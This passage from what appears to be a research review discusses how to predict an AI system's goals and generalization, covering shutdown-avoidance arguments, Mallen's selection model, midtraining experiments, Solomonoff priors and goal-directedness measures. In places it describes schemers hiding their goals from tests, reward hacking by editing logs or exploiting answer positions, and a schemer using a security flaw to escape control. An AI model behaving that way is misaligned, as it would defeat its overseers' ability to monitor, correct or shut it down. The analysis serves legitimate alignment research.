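The result predicts behavior in a new situation without identifying the agent's goal, which the objection to the predictive criterion seemed to rule out. But it assumes that a goal and its partner are equally likely. Suppose that training on other tasks makes networks a hundred times more likely to learn a goal that favors obeying a shutdown command than any one of its nine partners. Ninety percent of the goals would still favor avoiding shutdown, but the probability that the agent avoids it would be 9/109, or about 8%. The swap shows which goals are compatible with the training data, but not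 how often training produces them.

Alex Turner, who had proved earlier theorems of this kind, made the same criticism using a real maze-solving network. A goal drawn evenly from the compatible set could reward almost anything outside training, so the assumption gave very little probability to what the network later did. Turner had predicted that behavior fairly well from which features had accompanied reward. He argued that an assumption that does badly in cases people can check deserves less trust in other cases. Krakovna agreed that the compatible set doesn't generally predict how networks generalize, but said it can still predict a tendency to seek power, because so many different goals share that tendency.

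Turner accepted that the prediction follows from the assumptions and disputed only that they are likely to hold. Krakovna's reply would be enough if every plausible inductive bias gave most of its weight to goals that favor staying on. That may be true, but the theorem doesn't prove it, because it covers only one bias.

### What selection leaves undecided

Mallen's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) analyzes the training process itself. It treats an AI's decisions as the result of many "cognitive patterns", computations inside the system that influence its actions. Training strengthens a pattern if the actions it causes lead to reward. To find out how strongly training favors a given motivation, one draws a causal diagram that includes what the AI wants and checks whether pursuing it would also increase the motivation's influence.

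Mallen's main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from another model. Wanting to pass only the *correct* tests is at a disadvantage, because some tests contain errors and the agent is rewarded for passing those too. Whether training reinforces wanting a high reward figure in the log files depends on how the agent pursues it. If the agent edits the logs without affecting the reward used in training, the motivation isn't reinforced. If its best option is to pass tests, which raises both the logged figure and the actual reward, the motivation is reinforced even though the logs don't affect training.

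In this way the model can rule out some motivations, or at least provide evidence against them. If the reward is flawed, the motivations that developers intended won't score best. But all three kinds of AI described earlier (fitness-seekers, schemers and well-tuned kludges) can get the highest possible score. Mallen therefore adds "implicit priors", which cover everything other than reward that affects which motivation emerges.

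These priors favor different candidates:

- Simplicity may favor fitness-seekers and schemers, since one general motivation can replace many special ones.
- Counting favors schemers over fitness-seekers, for Carlsmith's reasons.
- Speed favors kludges, because a ready-made habit is quicker than working out what would earn reward. It also favors fitness-seekers over schemers, who have to reason about their long-term goal as well.
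- A schemer that does nothing in training except earn reward may gradually lose its other goal and become a reward-seeker.
- The intended motivation may have an advantage if the AI has read a great deal about it.

Mallen doesn't put numbers on any of these, so the model shows which candidates remain possible but not much about which will prevail. The relocation claim describes this situation fairly well.

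This could change, because several of the implicit priors are claims about training that people can test. For example, Mallen observes that many current models finish training without learning some ways of cheating that would have been rewarded, because they never happened to try them. Their behavior stays closer to what they learned earlier from imitating human text. Researchers can measure this bias by changing that text.

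Some tests can also separate the candidates directly. Developers might credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful and make clear that they will retrain it if it accepts. An AI that wants reward should accept, while one that wants to keep its influence should refuse, as should a schemer that needs that influence. This test would not distinguish the last two candidates, but it would replace part of the prior with evidence.

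The model also has gaps that more measurement of the same kind would not fill. What an AI learns early can determine what it tries later, so the order of training may matter in ways that a single diagram doesn't show. In the follow-up post, Mallen adds that an AI's motivations might come mainly from reflection, in which it thinks about its own aims and revises them. If so, an observer who knew exactly which motivations training rewards could still be wrong about the ones the AI ends up with.

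### Experiments with two possible generalizations

Several recent experiments measure b, or something close to it, by training systems on data that fit two generalizations and checking which one they adopt.

Brown and Young did the most systematic work, on maze agents that learned to reach an object of a particular color and shape. An agent trained only to find a red cross could afterward prefer crosses of any color or red objects of any shape. Shape tended to matter more, as anyone who knew the earlier findings about the agents' type of image-processing network could have predicted.

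Brown and Young went on to predict the preferences themselves from the training history. They gave each agent a small set of hidden numbers, one for each color or shape, and simulated how training would change them. For an agent that starts with no preferences and trains on one object, their result amounts to

value of a new object = c × similarity(new, trained) / similarity(trained, trained),

where c is a constant that reflects how reliably agents pursue the object they train on. The similarities are not the experimenters' own opinion of which objects look alike. They come from fitting the model to the choices of other agents. The fitted model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents, while each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters.

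Suppose, as a rough illustration, c is 5, a black cross is 0.7 times as similar to a red cross as the red cross is to itself, and a red ring is 0.4 times as similar. The black cross then has a value of 3.5 and the red ring a value of 2, so the model predicts that an agent trained on red crosses will choose the black cross over the red ring by odds of e^1.5, or about 4.5 to 1.

The important test was on kinds of training that the model had not been fitted to. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents that had trained on a single object, then used it to predict the preferences of agents that had trained on one object and then another. It predicted these successfully, and better than the alternatives they tried. The same was true when they fitted it to agents trained without distracting objects and applied it to agents trained with them. An observer with this model has a prior over how an untested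 agent will generalize, and good reason to trust it, at least in these mazes. However, all the agents had the same architecture and learning algorithm, and the predictions were far from perfect. A version that ignored the order of training did almost as well, even though Brown and Young saw clear cases where order mattered.

Language models provide a different kind of evidence, because researchers can alter the bias on purpose. Anthropic trained two copies of a model on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses. One copy's documents said the reason was affordability, and the other's said it was pro-American values. Anthropic then trained both copies on the same conversations about cheese, and each generalized to the value in its own documents.

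Baines, Bostock and colleagues tried this at a larger scale in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026). They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk might follow a charter, which ranks crews by criteria other than price, such as how few voyages they have had that year, or it might choose the cheapest crews. The researchers first trained models on documents about one kind of clerk or the other, a stage called midtraining. All the models then saw the same 8,192 worked examples, in which the charter and the price always favored the same choice.

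When following the charter and choosing the cheapest crews required different choices, a large model trained earlier on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time. The same model trained earlier on profit documents instead chose the cheapest crews 92% of the time. The examples were consistent with either behavior, and the earlier documents determined how the model generalized, in the direction the researchers had intended.

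Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the other motive. The charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%, and the profit model's rate of choosing the cheapest crews fell from 92% to 46%. They found it surprising that so few examples could undo so much midtraining. A Bayesian might have been less surprised. The ambiguous examples fit both motives equally well and so carry no weight. If each of the 164 others is even 10% more probable under one motive, together they shift the odds by a factor of 1.1^164, or about six million. (A network isn't an ideal Bayesian, of course, and the profit model's 46% suggests a mixture of motives and not a clean switch.)

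In ordinary conversation, the two versions of the charter model showed equal knowledge of the charter and endorsed it at roughly equal rates. An observer who formed a prior by interviewing them would therefore have expected the same behavior from both, and would have been badly wrong about one.

The training method also mattered. Baines and colleagues trained a different model with reinforcement learning instead of worked examples, without letting it reason first. Charter documents raised its rate of following the charter by only 8%, compared with 34% when training used worked examples. It mostly chose the cheapest crews with or without the documents. When the researchers let it reason, it often discussed the charter's rules in its reasoning, sometimes quoting them word for word, and then chose the cheapest crews anyway.

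*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes another case, in which a model trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. "Choose the correct answer" and "choose A" earned the same reward, and the model came to rely entirely on the shortcut of choosing by position. This was fairly predictable, because researchers had already documented that language models favor certain positions in such questions.

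Some theory also predicts when to expect a shortcut. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) reports that Kawata and colleagues studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on a task that they could solve either by finding matching content earlier in the text or by a shortcut, relying on its position. Only the first solution works on new kinds of text. Kawata and colleagues derived a measure of how varied the training data are, which predicts a sharp change from the shortcut to the general solution as variety increases. An observer can use this measure to work out from the data, before training, which generalization to expect.

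### From small cases to large ones

These results refute the strongest form of the relocation claim, because people have found out by experiment which priors over generalizations are better. But every measurement of b comes from particular networks, data and methods, and observers who want to apply it to others must again predict new cases from old ones. For example, all of Brown and Young's agents fit both "training favors shape over color" and "training favors shape over color in networks below a certain size, and color in larger ones".

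Biases do change with the details of training, so this is more than an idle, grue-like worry. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) discusses a type of very simple network whose bias can be calculated exactly. Depending on how training starts, particularly the scale of the initial weights, the network finds the solution with either the smallest sum of squared weights or the smallest sum of absolute weights.

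The difference shows up even with a single training example. Suppose an input has two features, with values 2 and 1, and the correct output is 2. Any weights with 2w₁ + w₂ = 2 fit. The smallest sum of absolute weights is at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, which ignores the second feature. The smallest sum of squares is at w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = 0.4, which uses both. On a new input with feature values 0 and 1, the first pair of weights gives 0 and the second gives 0.4. The two networks have the same architecture and training data, but an observer who had measured the bias with one starting scale would predict the wrong output for the other.

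There are similar reasons for caution in larger systems. Belrose and Pope relied on a preference for smooth functions, but *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models lean toward rougher functions when they infer a pattern from examples in their prompt, and that further training can shift this tendency. The two findings are compatible because learning from a prompt is a different process from adjusting weights, but they show that a preference found in one kind of learning can't be assumed to hold in the other. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from OpenAI, reports that documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in closely related settings, but that the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained for reasoning.

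The effect of midtraining can also depend on the model's size. Baines and colleagues also midtrained a model with 4 billion parameters, and this made no difference to its behavior at any amount they tested. Midtraining did affect models with 12 billion or more parameters. A researcher who had tested only the small model would have concluded that earlier documents don't affect which motive a model learns.

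A little arithmetic shows what more small experiments can and cannot do. Suppose that 18 of 20 small runs adopt generalization A. An observer who began with no view about the frequency would give A a probability of 19/22, or about 86%, in the next small run. For a large system, the observer also needs a probability λ that the bias carries over. If it doesn't carry over, suppose that A and its rival are equally likely. Then

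P(A in the large system) = 0.86λ + 0.5(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.9 this is about 83%, and with λ = 0.3 it is about 61%. A thousand more small runs would make the 86% more exact but would provide no information about λ. The observer needs a prior for λ, so the regress the critics describe is real.

Evidence from pairs of cases can bear on λ, however. Researchers can measure a bias at one size, predict it at the next, and check. Brown and Young did this with kinds of training instead of sizes. If such predictions succeed 17 times out of 20, a high λ for the next step is reasonable. If they mostly fail, as predictions from the small model would have, it isn't. This reasoning relies on a further prior about whether the next step resembles the earlier ones, but so does an engineer's when testing a small bridge before building a larger one. Few such predictions have been tested for AI so far. *Language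 Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) lists describing the inductive biases of different networks as work still to do, and says that people choose a training method for given data largely by trial and error.

Schemers are a harder case than size alone would suggest. A CoinRun agent cannot scheme, because it doesn't know it is in training and could not plan around that fact if it did. The share of schemers among small agents is therefore zero regardless of what more capable systems will do, so measuring it provides no evidence about those systems. Only runs with systems that understand their situation could be informative, and a schemer among those would try to produce the same results as a system with the intended goal. Researchers can still study the components of scheming separately, for example by measuring how readily such systems pick up long-term goals, or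 whether they act differently when they believe nobody is checking. To estimate the probability of scheming from those measurements, researchers would have to assume something about how the components combine, and nobody has yet tested that assumption in a system able to hide whether it is scheming.

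## What it means to call a goal a compressed description of behavior

An observer who can't measure how training generalizes might rank goals by how much they shorten the description of what a system does. "It wants the coin" takes four words, while a list of an agent's moves on ten thousand levels would take thousands of lines. A utility function that rewards a robot for exactly the twitches it makes is as long as the list of twitches, so it doesn't shorten the description.

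The idea owes a lot to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. He called treating a thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires "the intentional stance", and he thought people were right to take it whenever it helped them predict the thing. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned this into a calculation in *Agents and Devices*.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare two ways an observer can describe the same system. The observer can describe it as a device, by giving a rule that maps inputs directly to outputs, or as an agent, by giving a goal from which a planner computes the outputs.

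They take their examples from Dennett. A falling stone is better described as a device, because Newton's laws directly predict its parabolic path, which "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, plays well even without searching ahead. Describing it as a device would require listing a great many seemingly arbitrary weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A system can therefore count as an agent here even if it only reacts to the board in front of it.

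The calculation starts with a list of candidate rules. The observer gives each rule a prior weight w and averages the probabilities that the rules assign to the record:

D = Σ w(rule) × P(record | rule).

The observer then does the same with a list of goals:

G = Σ w(goal) × P(record | near-optimal pursuit of the goal).

A near-optimal agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest. The observer doesn't know ε and treats every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If agents and devices start out equally probable, Bayes' rule gives

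P(agent | record) = G / (G + D).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small maze with four colored balloons, which were the only goals they considered. Their devices responded to the type of cell in front of the triangle (six types) and its last move (four directions), which makes 24 contexts and about 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. The experimenters chose the triangle's routes, so the triangle had no hidden goal and the calculation classifies routes.

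| Route | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | Device | Over 10 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Toward magenta, then to green | Agent, if goals can change | 700 trillion to 1 |
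| 100 random steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

Most of these verdicts match intuition. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon still looks like an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. But the verdict on the route that changes direction depends on Orseau and colleagues' extra assumption that the goal can switch at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). Without that assumption, the same route favors "device" by about a trillion to 1. The assumption is reasonable, since people do change their minds, but it isn't derived from the route.

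### The same ten steps under two priors

A smaller case shows the effect of the prior more clearly. Suppose the triangle moves right ten times. Each time it is in the same context, having just moved right and facing an empty cell, and moving right is the single best move toward the red balloon.

An agent that wants the red balloon takes all ten steps with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰, which averages to 1/11 over all values of ε. If there are N candidate goals with equal weights, and the others fit badly, then

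G ≈ (1/11) × (1/N).

For devices, Orseau and colleagues treat every way of dividing probability among the four actions as equally likely. Ten identical actions in one context then have the probability

D = 3! × 10! / 13! = 1/286 ≈ 0.0035.

With four candidate goals, G is about 0.023 and the probability of "agent" is about 87%. With 400 candidate goals, G is about 0.00023 and the probability falls to about 6%. The two descriptions are equally probable at 26 goals. The triangle made the same ten moves in every case, and only the observer's list of possible goals changed.

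The list also affects predictions. Suppose the triangle meets a wall for the first time, and the best way to the red balloon is up. Given its record so far, an agent with that goal goes up with probability 11/12. The device mixture has no data for this context, so it gives each of the four actions probability 1/4. Each observer weights these two predictions by the probabilities of the goal and the device mixture. The observer whose list has four goals then expects the triangle to go up with a probability of about 83%, while the observer whose list has 400 goals expects it with a probability of about 29%. This difference comes from the lists, which makes it a small example of the relocation claim.

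The device side has the same weakness. If each device instead has one preferred action per context, and takes it with the same unknown reliability as agents, then D is (1/4) × (1/11), the same value that four goals give, and the probability of "agent" drops from 87% to 50%.

The choice of prior matters less when behavior is more varied. If the triangle makes ten best moves in each of two contexts, the record has a probability of (1/286)², or about 0.000012, under the original device mixture. One goal covers both contexts, so even with 400 candidate goals, the record has a probability of 1/(21 × 400), or about 0.00012, under the goal mixture. This brings the probability of "agent" back up to 91%.

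If a hypothesis gives a record probability p, the record's description length under that hypothesis is about log₂(1/p) bits. The device mixture needs about 8 bits for every context that the triangle visits ten times, while picking one goal out of 400 takes about 9 bits once. The unknown error rate adds a few more bits, growing slowly with the length of the record. So a goal compresses behavior when it replaces many separate rules. But this saving depends on the devices being simple, in that they learn each context from scratch and cannot contain a map of the maze.

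### Why the saving shrinks to a constant

Now let the observer consider every possible computer program as a device. The usual way to weight them is the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in the 1960s and which gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Let K(x) be the length of the shortest program that produces x. One way to write a program for a policy π is to write down its goal g, a planner and a description of the environment, and add a few lines that run the planner. Therefore

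K(π) ≤ K(g) + K(planner) + K(environment) + c,

where c is the length of those few lines. The result is a device, since it takes inputs to outputs like any other program.

The translation also works in reverse. Any policy π can be rewritten as a goal g_π, the trivial one that rewards whatever π would do, and this takes only a few more lines:

K(g_π) ≤ K(π) + c′.

Then a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward reproduces π. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) uses both translations to show that simplicity can't separate a planner from its goal.

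Together, the two inequalities mean that describing a policy by its goal saves at most a constant number of bits. If the observer counts the planner and the environment as part of the description, the constant is c. If the observer takes them as given, as in the maze, the constant includes their length and may be large, but it doesn't grow as the record gets longer.

This limits what Bayes' rule can do. If each translation adds at most 10 bits to a description and the system never randomizes, the record can never shift the odds between "agent" and "device" by more than a factor of about 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in either direction, even after a million steps. Orseau and colleagues point out that the bias in a universal prior quickly vanishes with evidence. This is true of predictions about the rest of the record, but it doesn't settle whether the system is an agent, because each description has a counterpart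 of the other kind that predicts exactly the same behavior.

In the AlphaGo example, the long list of weights describes the policy network as a device, but it isn't necessarily the shortest such description. A program that repeats the network's training from the original data and random seed would produce the same weights and might be much shorter.

### What limited computing restores

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that standard measures of information go wrong because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned without any human games. The rules of the game and the learning algorithm are both easy to write down, so on the standard measures the trained network contains almost no information, although it is large and plays better than any human. But using that short description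 to predict the network's next move would mean retraining the network, which is impractical.

They propose to count only programs that run within a time limit T. The best description of data X is then the program P that minimizes

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and the other term is the average number of bits still needed to write down the data with its help. A tighter limit can rule out the shortest programs and leave only longer ones.

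Suppose a system heads for one square in a maze of 10,000 squares, and an observer has the map. A table that lists one of four moves for each square takes 20,000 bits, while naming the target square takes about 14. With plenty of time, the observer can predict the moves without the table, using those 14 bits and a path-finding routine of perhaps 1,000 bits. But if the observer has to predict each move faster than the routine can run, they may need the table.

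The goal is then much shorter than any usable device, but only for an observer who already has a fast planner, as people often do. A chess player predicts a strong opponent by looking for a good move, using skills that took years to acquire but apply to a new opponent without further training. For an observer without such a planner, "it wants to win" is short but yields few predictions. Finzi and colleagues discuss an extreme case, in which a cipher stretches a short secret key into a long string. The string has a very short description, but if the cipher is secure, an observer with realistic computing power and no key can't predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing.

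So limits on computing do restore a difference between goals and other descriptions, but the difference depends on the observer as well as the system. Orseau and colleagues encountered this problem when they considered the speed prior, a relative of the universal prior that also penalizes slow programs. Their set-up doesn't count the agent's planning time, so if devices are penalized for computing time, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals, with a weight of 2^−2ℓ instead of 2^−ℓ, but nothing in a system's behavior determines whether doubling is the right correction.

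A compression can depend on the observer and still be real. Finzi and colleagues describe Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off. An observer with unlimited computing power could simulate every cell, but a limited one does better by learning about the objects that emerge, such as gliders, which are small patterns that travel across the grid. Gliders aren't written into the rules, but anyone can check a prediction about where one will be in a hundred steps. Goals could likewise be patterns that help limited observers predict behavior they could never compute in full.

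### Which language to count in

The number of bits also depends on the language. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the shortest descriptions of the same object differ by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the languages:

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C.

C is the same for every object x, but Armstrong and Mindermann note that it can be arbitrarily large. Someone could invent a language that gives a favorite pair of goal and planner the one-character name "0" and gives all the alternatives very long names.

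Even a small difference in description length can matter. Suppose "get the coin" takes 5 bits in one language and "go right" takes 8. The universal prior then favors the coin by 2³, or 8 to 1, while in a language with the lengths swapped it favors going right by the same odds. If the coin is at the right-hand end of every level, both goals predict the same behavior, so observers using the two languages will keep their original odds however many levels they watch.

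*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) replies that the language matters only for short records. For any short record, some language predicts whatever continuation one likes, but predictions in different languages converge as the record grows. A theorem supports this reply by showing that, for any sequence a program can produce, the total number of wrong predictions has a limit, which a change of language raises only by a constant. The paper also suggests lengthening the record by putting existing scientific knowledge in front of it.

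That is reassuring for someone who makes many predictions of the same kind, but less so if one wrong prediction would be a disaster or if the important situation never comes up. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the second problem can be severe for AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a universal prior to choose its actions. For any computable policy, such as going around in a loop, they construct a universal prior that assigns high weight to a world that looks normal as long as the agent follows the policy but gives no reward ever again once it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy for as long as it expects more than some tiny reward from doing so. Since it never deviates, it never finds out that the real world wouldn't punish it this way.

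Similarly, when an observer watches a system only in familiar situations, more observations correct the predictions about those situations but may leave the rest of the prior unchanged. Adding scientific knowledge to the record helps if it bears on the unfamiliar situations, as experiments on how training generalizes do. In that case, the experiments, rather than the bit count, support the predictions about unfamiliar situations.

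Leike and Hutter discuss two ways to pick a natural language for counting bits. Markus Müller tried to weight languages by how easily they simulate one another, but the weights never settle on fixed values. Admitting only languages with short translations to and from a reference language just moves the choice to the reference language. This restriction may also fail to exclude the biased language in Leike and Hutter's own construction. The ordinary language needs only log₂(1/ε) bits of translation into the biased one, where ε is the tiny payoff, so about 10 bits if ε is a thousandth. The translation in the other direction has to include the favored policy, but a simple policy also takes few bits.

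*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) raises the further problem that no computable approximation of the universal prior has the same long-run behavior as the prior. Defenders usually answer that people can approximate the prior even though it is impossible to compute, but if they rely on approximations, they can't also rely on convergence to remove the dependence on language. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) questions whether simplicity is what makes the method good. The method's distinctive virtue is its reliability across every computable pattern, and it isn't clear what the preference for short programs adds to that.

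Counting bits can still be useful despite these problems, but the claim that "the goal is the shorter description" is incomplete until someone names the language, the time limit and the rival descriptions. Once those are fixed, two people will get the same answer.

### Scoring a goal against chance

The observer can avoid some of these choices by comparing a goal only with random guessing, not with other descriptions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a score based on this comparison, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG).

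To compute it, they first need to know what a goal predicts for agents of different competence. For each level of success an agent could have, they take the policy that is as random as possible while still achieving that level. In the settings they test, this policy picks action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(β × Q(s, a)), where Q measures how much utility the agent can expect if it takes that action and goes on acting in the same noisy way. At β = 0 the agent acts at random, and as β grows it gets closer to perfect play. The score of a policy π for a utility function U is

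MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ],

where the sum runs over the decisions that π makes, and n is the number of actions available at each one. So the score measures how much better the goal predicts the decisions than guessing does, at whatever level of competence fits best.

Suppose a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes toward it 80% of the time. With the best β, the predicted probability of going toward the cheese is also 80%, and the average logarithm of the predicted probability is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one decision between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because reliably missing the cheese doesn't happen by chance either, and they mention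 that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

A score of 0.69 is one bit, which is enough to record one left-or-right decision, so MEG measures compression too. But it doesn't count the bits needed to write down the goal. In the ten-step example, the score is 10 × ln 4, or about 13.9, whether the observer started with four candidate goals or 400. The score also doesn't account for the device "always move right", which predicts the same ten steps equally well.

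MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to reach a corner without being blown off a cliff by the wind. When they made the agent act at random more often, its score fell toward zero. They also tested optimal agents with targets of one to four squares. As the target grew, the score for the true goal fell, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that an agent is trying. But when they searched for the goal that best fit the behavior, the score stayed high. The agents always headed for the nearest target squares, so a goal that rewarded only those squares predicted their behavior better than the goal they were optimal for.

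MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge two limits of MEG. An observer has to choose which variables the goal may refer to, and if these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the top score. For this reason, they see little point in scoring a language model's goals for the text it produces. MEG also covers only situations the system normally encounters, so, like Akaike's method, it can't distinguish "get the coin" from "reach the end" if the coin never moves. MEG therefore measures how well a goal fits familiar behavior, while the predictive criterion concerns behavior in new situations.

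Scores of this type also fail to separate goals from competence. Arghal and colleagues compared their language model's moves with those of a perfect player and found a worse match on larger grids and on grids with more obstacles. The match also got steadily worse with distance from the goal, up to about 20 steps. This is probably because the model planned less well from farther away, not because it was less directed at the goal. Rajcic and Søgaard point to a method by Everitt and colleagues that addresses this problem by first measuring a system's abilities and then measuring how fully it uses them on a task.

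### One system, many goals

The mouse might want cheese, or only this particular piece. Rajcic and Søgaard call this kind of problem granularity, and they doubt there is a general way to choose between a goal and the same goal with an extra condition that the record doesn't test.

Counting bits penalizes overly narrow goals. If an extra condition takes 8 bits to write down, the goal that includes it starts out 256 times less probable than the goal without it, and stays that much less probable if the condition doesn't improve the predictions. MEG has no such penalty, which is why an overly narrow goal could score higher than the true one in CliffWorld. However, the penalty depends on the language. In a language with a short word for "cheddar" and no word for "cheese", the narrower goal could take fewer bits.

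They conclude that a goal-directedness score only measures how well a formal model fits a system, and can't be objective. Some of their examples are unconvincing. In a grid with no cheese, MEG gives every mouse a score of zero, and they object that this makes all behavior equally directed at cheese. But a score of zero means the behavior provides no evidence of the goal, which is correct if there is no cheese to find. MacDermott and colleagues state that a lack of evidence doesn't imply a lack of goals.

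The example with two mice is stronger. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the other may be reasoning about it in turn. MEG assumes a single agent, with nothing else in its environment reasoning about it. Models that drop this assumption quickly become too large to compute, so for now MEG applies much better to a mouse alone in a maze than to a company in a market.

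Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether a system has a goal depends on a frame of reference, a set of prior decisions about matters such as where the system ends and what counts as meaningful pursuit. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. An observer needs a further principle to exclude such goals, and Abel and colleagues call the choice of principle arbitrary.

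"Arbitrary" seems too strong, because Abel and colleagues propose that people might choose between frames by how well each one predicts or explains behavior. If one frame leads to better forecasts of what the thermostat does in a heat wave, that is a reason to prefer it. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another. Nobody has a comparable rule for goals, and Abel and colleagues leave even the exact definition of a frame to later work.

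*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) gives the most general result of this kind. It interprets a system by attributing to it a goal and an environment that the system takes itself to be in, which needn't resemble the real one. An interpretation is permissible if the system's policy gives it the best possible chance of reaching the goal in that environment. Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, and most have many, which can differ greatly. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) proves that a system's behavior is the only best one under some interpretation exactly when the system never randomizes. Such a system can always be interpreted as believing that it would have no chance of success if it did anything else.

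McGregor and colleagues call this a no-go theorem of sorts and direct it at *Agents and Devices*. If every system is optimal for something, no behavior can reveal which systems are agents. The argument holds when all goals and environments are allowed, and the constant-overhead result leads to much the same conclusion there. It is weaker against the maze experiments, which allowed four goals and one known map. The triangle that ran in circles was optimal for some goal, but not for reaching any of the four balloons. The comparison was informative because of this restriction, which the observer had to choose.

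McGregor and colleagues agree that some interpretations are better than others, and admit that their framework doesn't yet provide a way to identify them. They suspect the answer lies in bounded rationality, the study of agents with limited memory or computing power. Limits on the agent alone seem unlikely to be enough. They leave fewer policies to compare, so a given policy is optimal for more goals and more interpretations are permissible. Limits on the observer look more promising, because they at least exclude goals that are as long as the behavior they describe.

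Rajcic and Søgaard discuss the practical reply that measures of goal-directedness may be useful tools even if goal-directedness is elusive in theory. They are sympathetic, provided that people state their assumptions and apply the measures only where those assumptions fit. The maze experiments come close to meeting this fair standard, since they specify the candidate goals, the devices and the map. They also rely on the assumption that the triangle has the same map of the maze as the observer. If the triangle heads away from the red balloon, that counts as evidence against its wanting the balloon, even though a triangle with a wrong map might want the balloon and set off in the wrong direction.

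## How far a known goal narrows predictions when the system's beliefs are unknown

A goal predicts behavior only together with beliefs, as the triangle with a wrong map illustrates. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of a pizza delivery drone. If the drone's map marks a highway as the delivery address, it will set the pizza down in traffic, even though it has the goal its owner intended.

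Beliefs matter just as much when the goal is bad. Imagine two schemers that both want to escape human control, and each finds a security flaw that would let it out. One believes the flaw is a real oversight and uses it, while the other suspects a test and reports it.

An observer could put a prior on a system's beliefs as well as on its goals, but then the objection to the predictive criterion would apply to both priors. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt avoid a prior on beliefs. They assume that the observer knows the goal, allow every set of beliefs that fits what the observer has seen, and work out what those sets have in common. The observer can then rule out any action that is inferior under all of them, without deciding which beliefs are likelier.

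### Grounding and the preference gap

A system's world model is, in effect, what it believes its actions will lead to. Bellot, Richens and Everitt represent it with equations for how each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors. These equations imply what would happen if someone stepped in and set a variable to a chosen value. The model needn't resemble anything inside the system, as long as the system acts as if it believed the model.

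They call a system *grounded* in an environment if its world model gives the right probabilities for everything that follows from each of its possible decisions there. A grounded system can still be wrong about other environments.

The *preference gap* between two actions is the expected utility of the first minus that of the second, calculated with the system's own world model. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap is between −1 and 1. A system that maximizes expected utility takes the first action if the gap is positive and the second if it is negative.

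A system is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if the observer can rule out at least one action, because some other action is better under every world model that fits the data. It is *strongly predictable* if the observer can rule out all actions but one. The two conditions are equivalent when there are only two actions.

### Two treatments and a second drug

Their main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1, and whose known goal is to cure as many patients as possible. Blood pressure, which has two levels (also 0 and 1), affects the outcome. So do hidden factors such as fitness, which divide the patients into five equally common kinds:

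| Kind | Blood pressure | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Fails | Works |
| B | 0 | Fails | Works |
| C | 0 | Works | Fails |
| D | 1 | Works | Works |
| E | 0 | Fails | Fails |

Nobody can see which kind a patient is, but the success rates can be observed. Treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. Among patients whose blood pressure is level 1, treatment 1 always works and treatment 0 works half the time. The AI has tried both treatments often enough to learn all these rates exactly, so it is grounded.

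Now suppose a hospital wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at level 1. This changes nothing for kinds A and D, who were at that level already. But nobody has ever seen kinds B, C and E treated at level 1, and two world models can disagree about them:

- In one model, treatment 1 now works for C and E but not for B, and treatment 0 works for none of the three. Treatment 1 then cures 80% of all patients and treatment 0 cures 20%.
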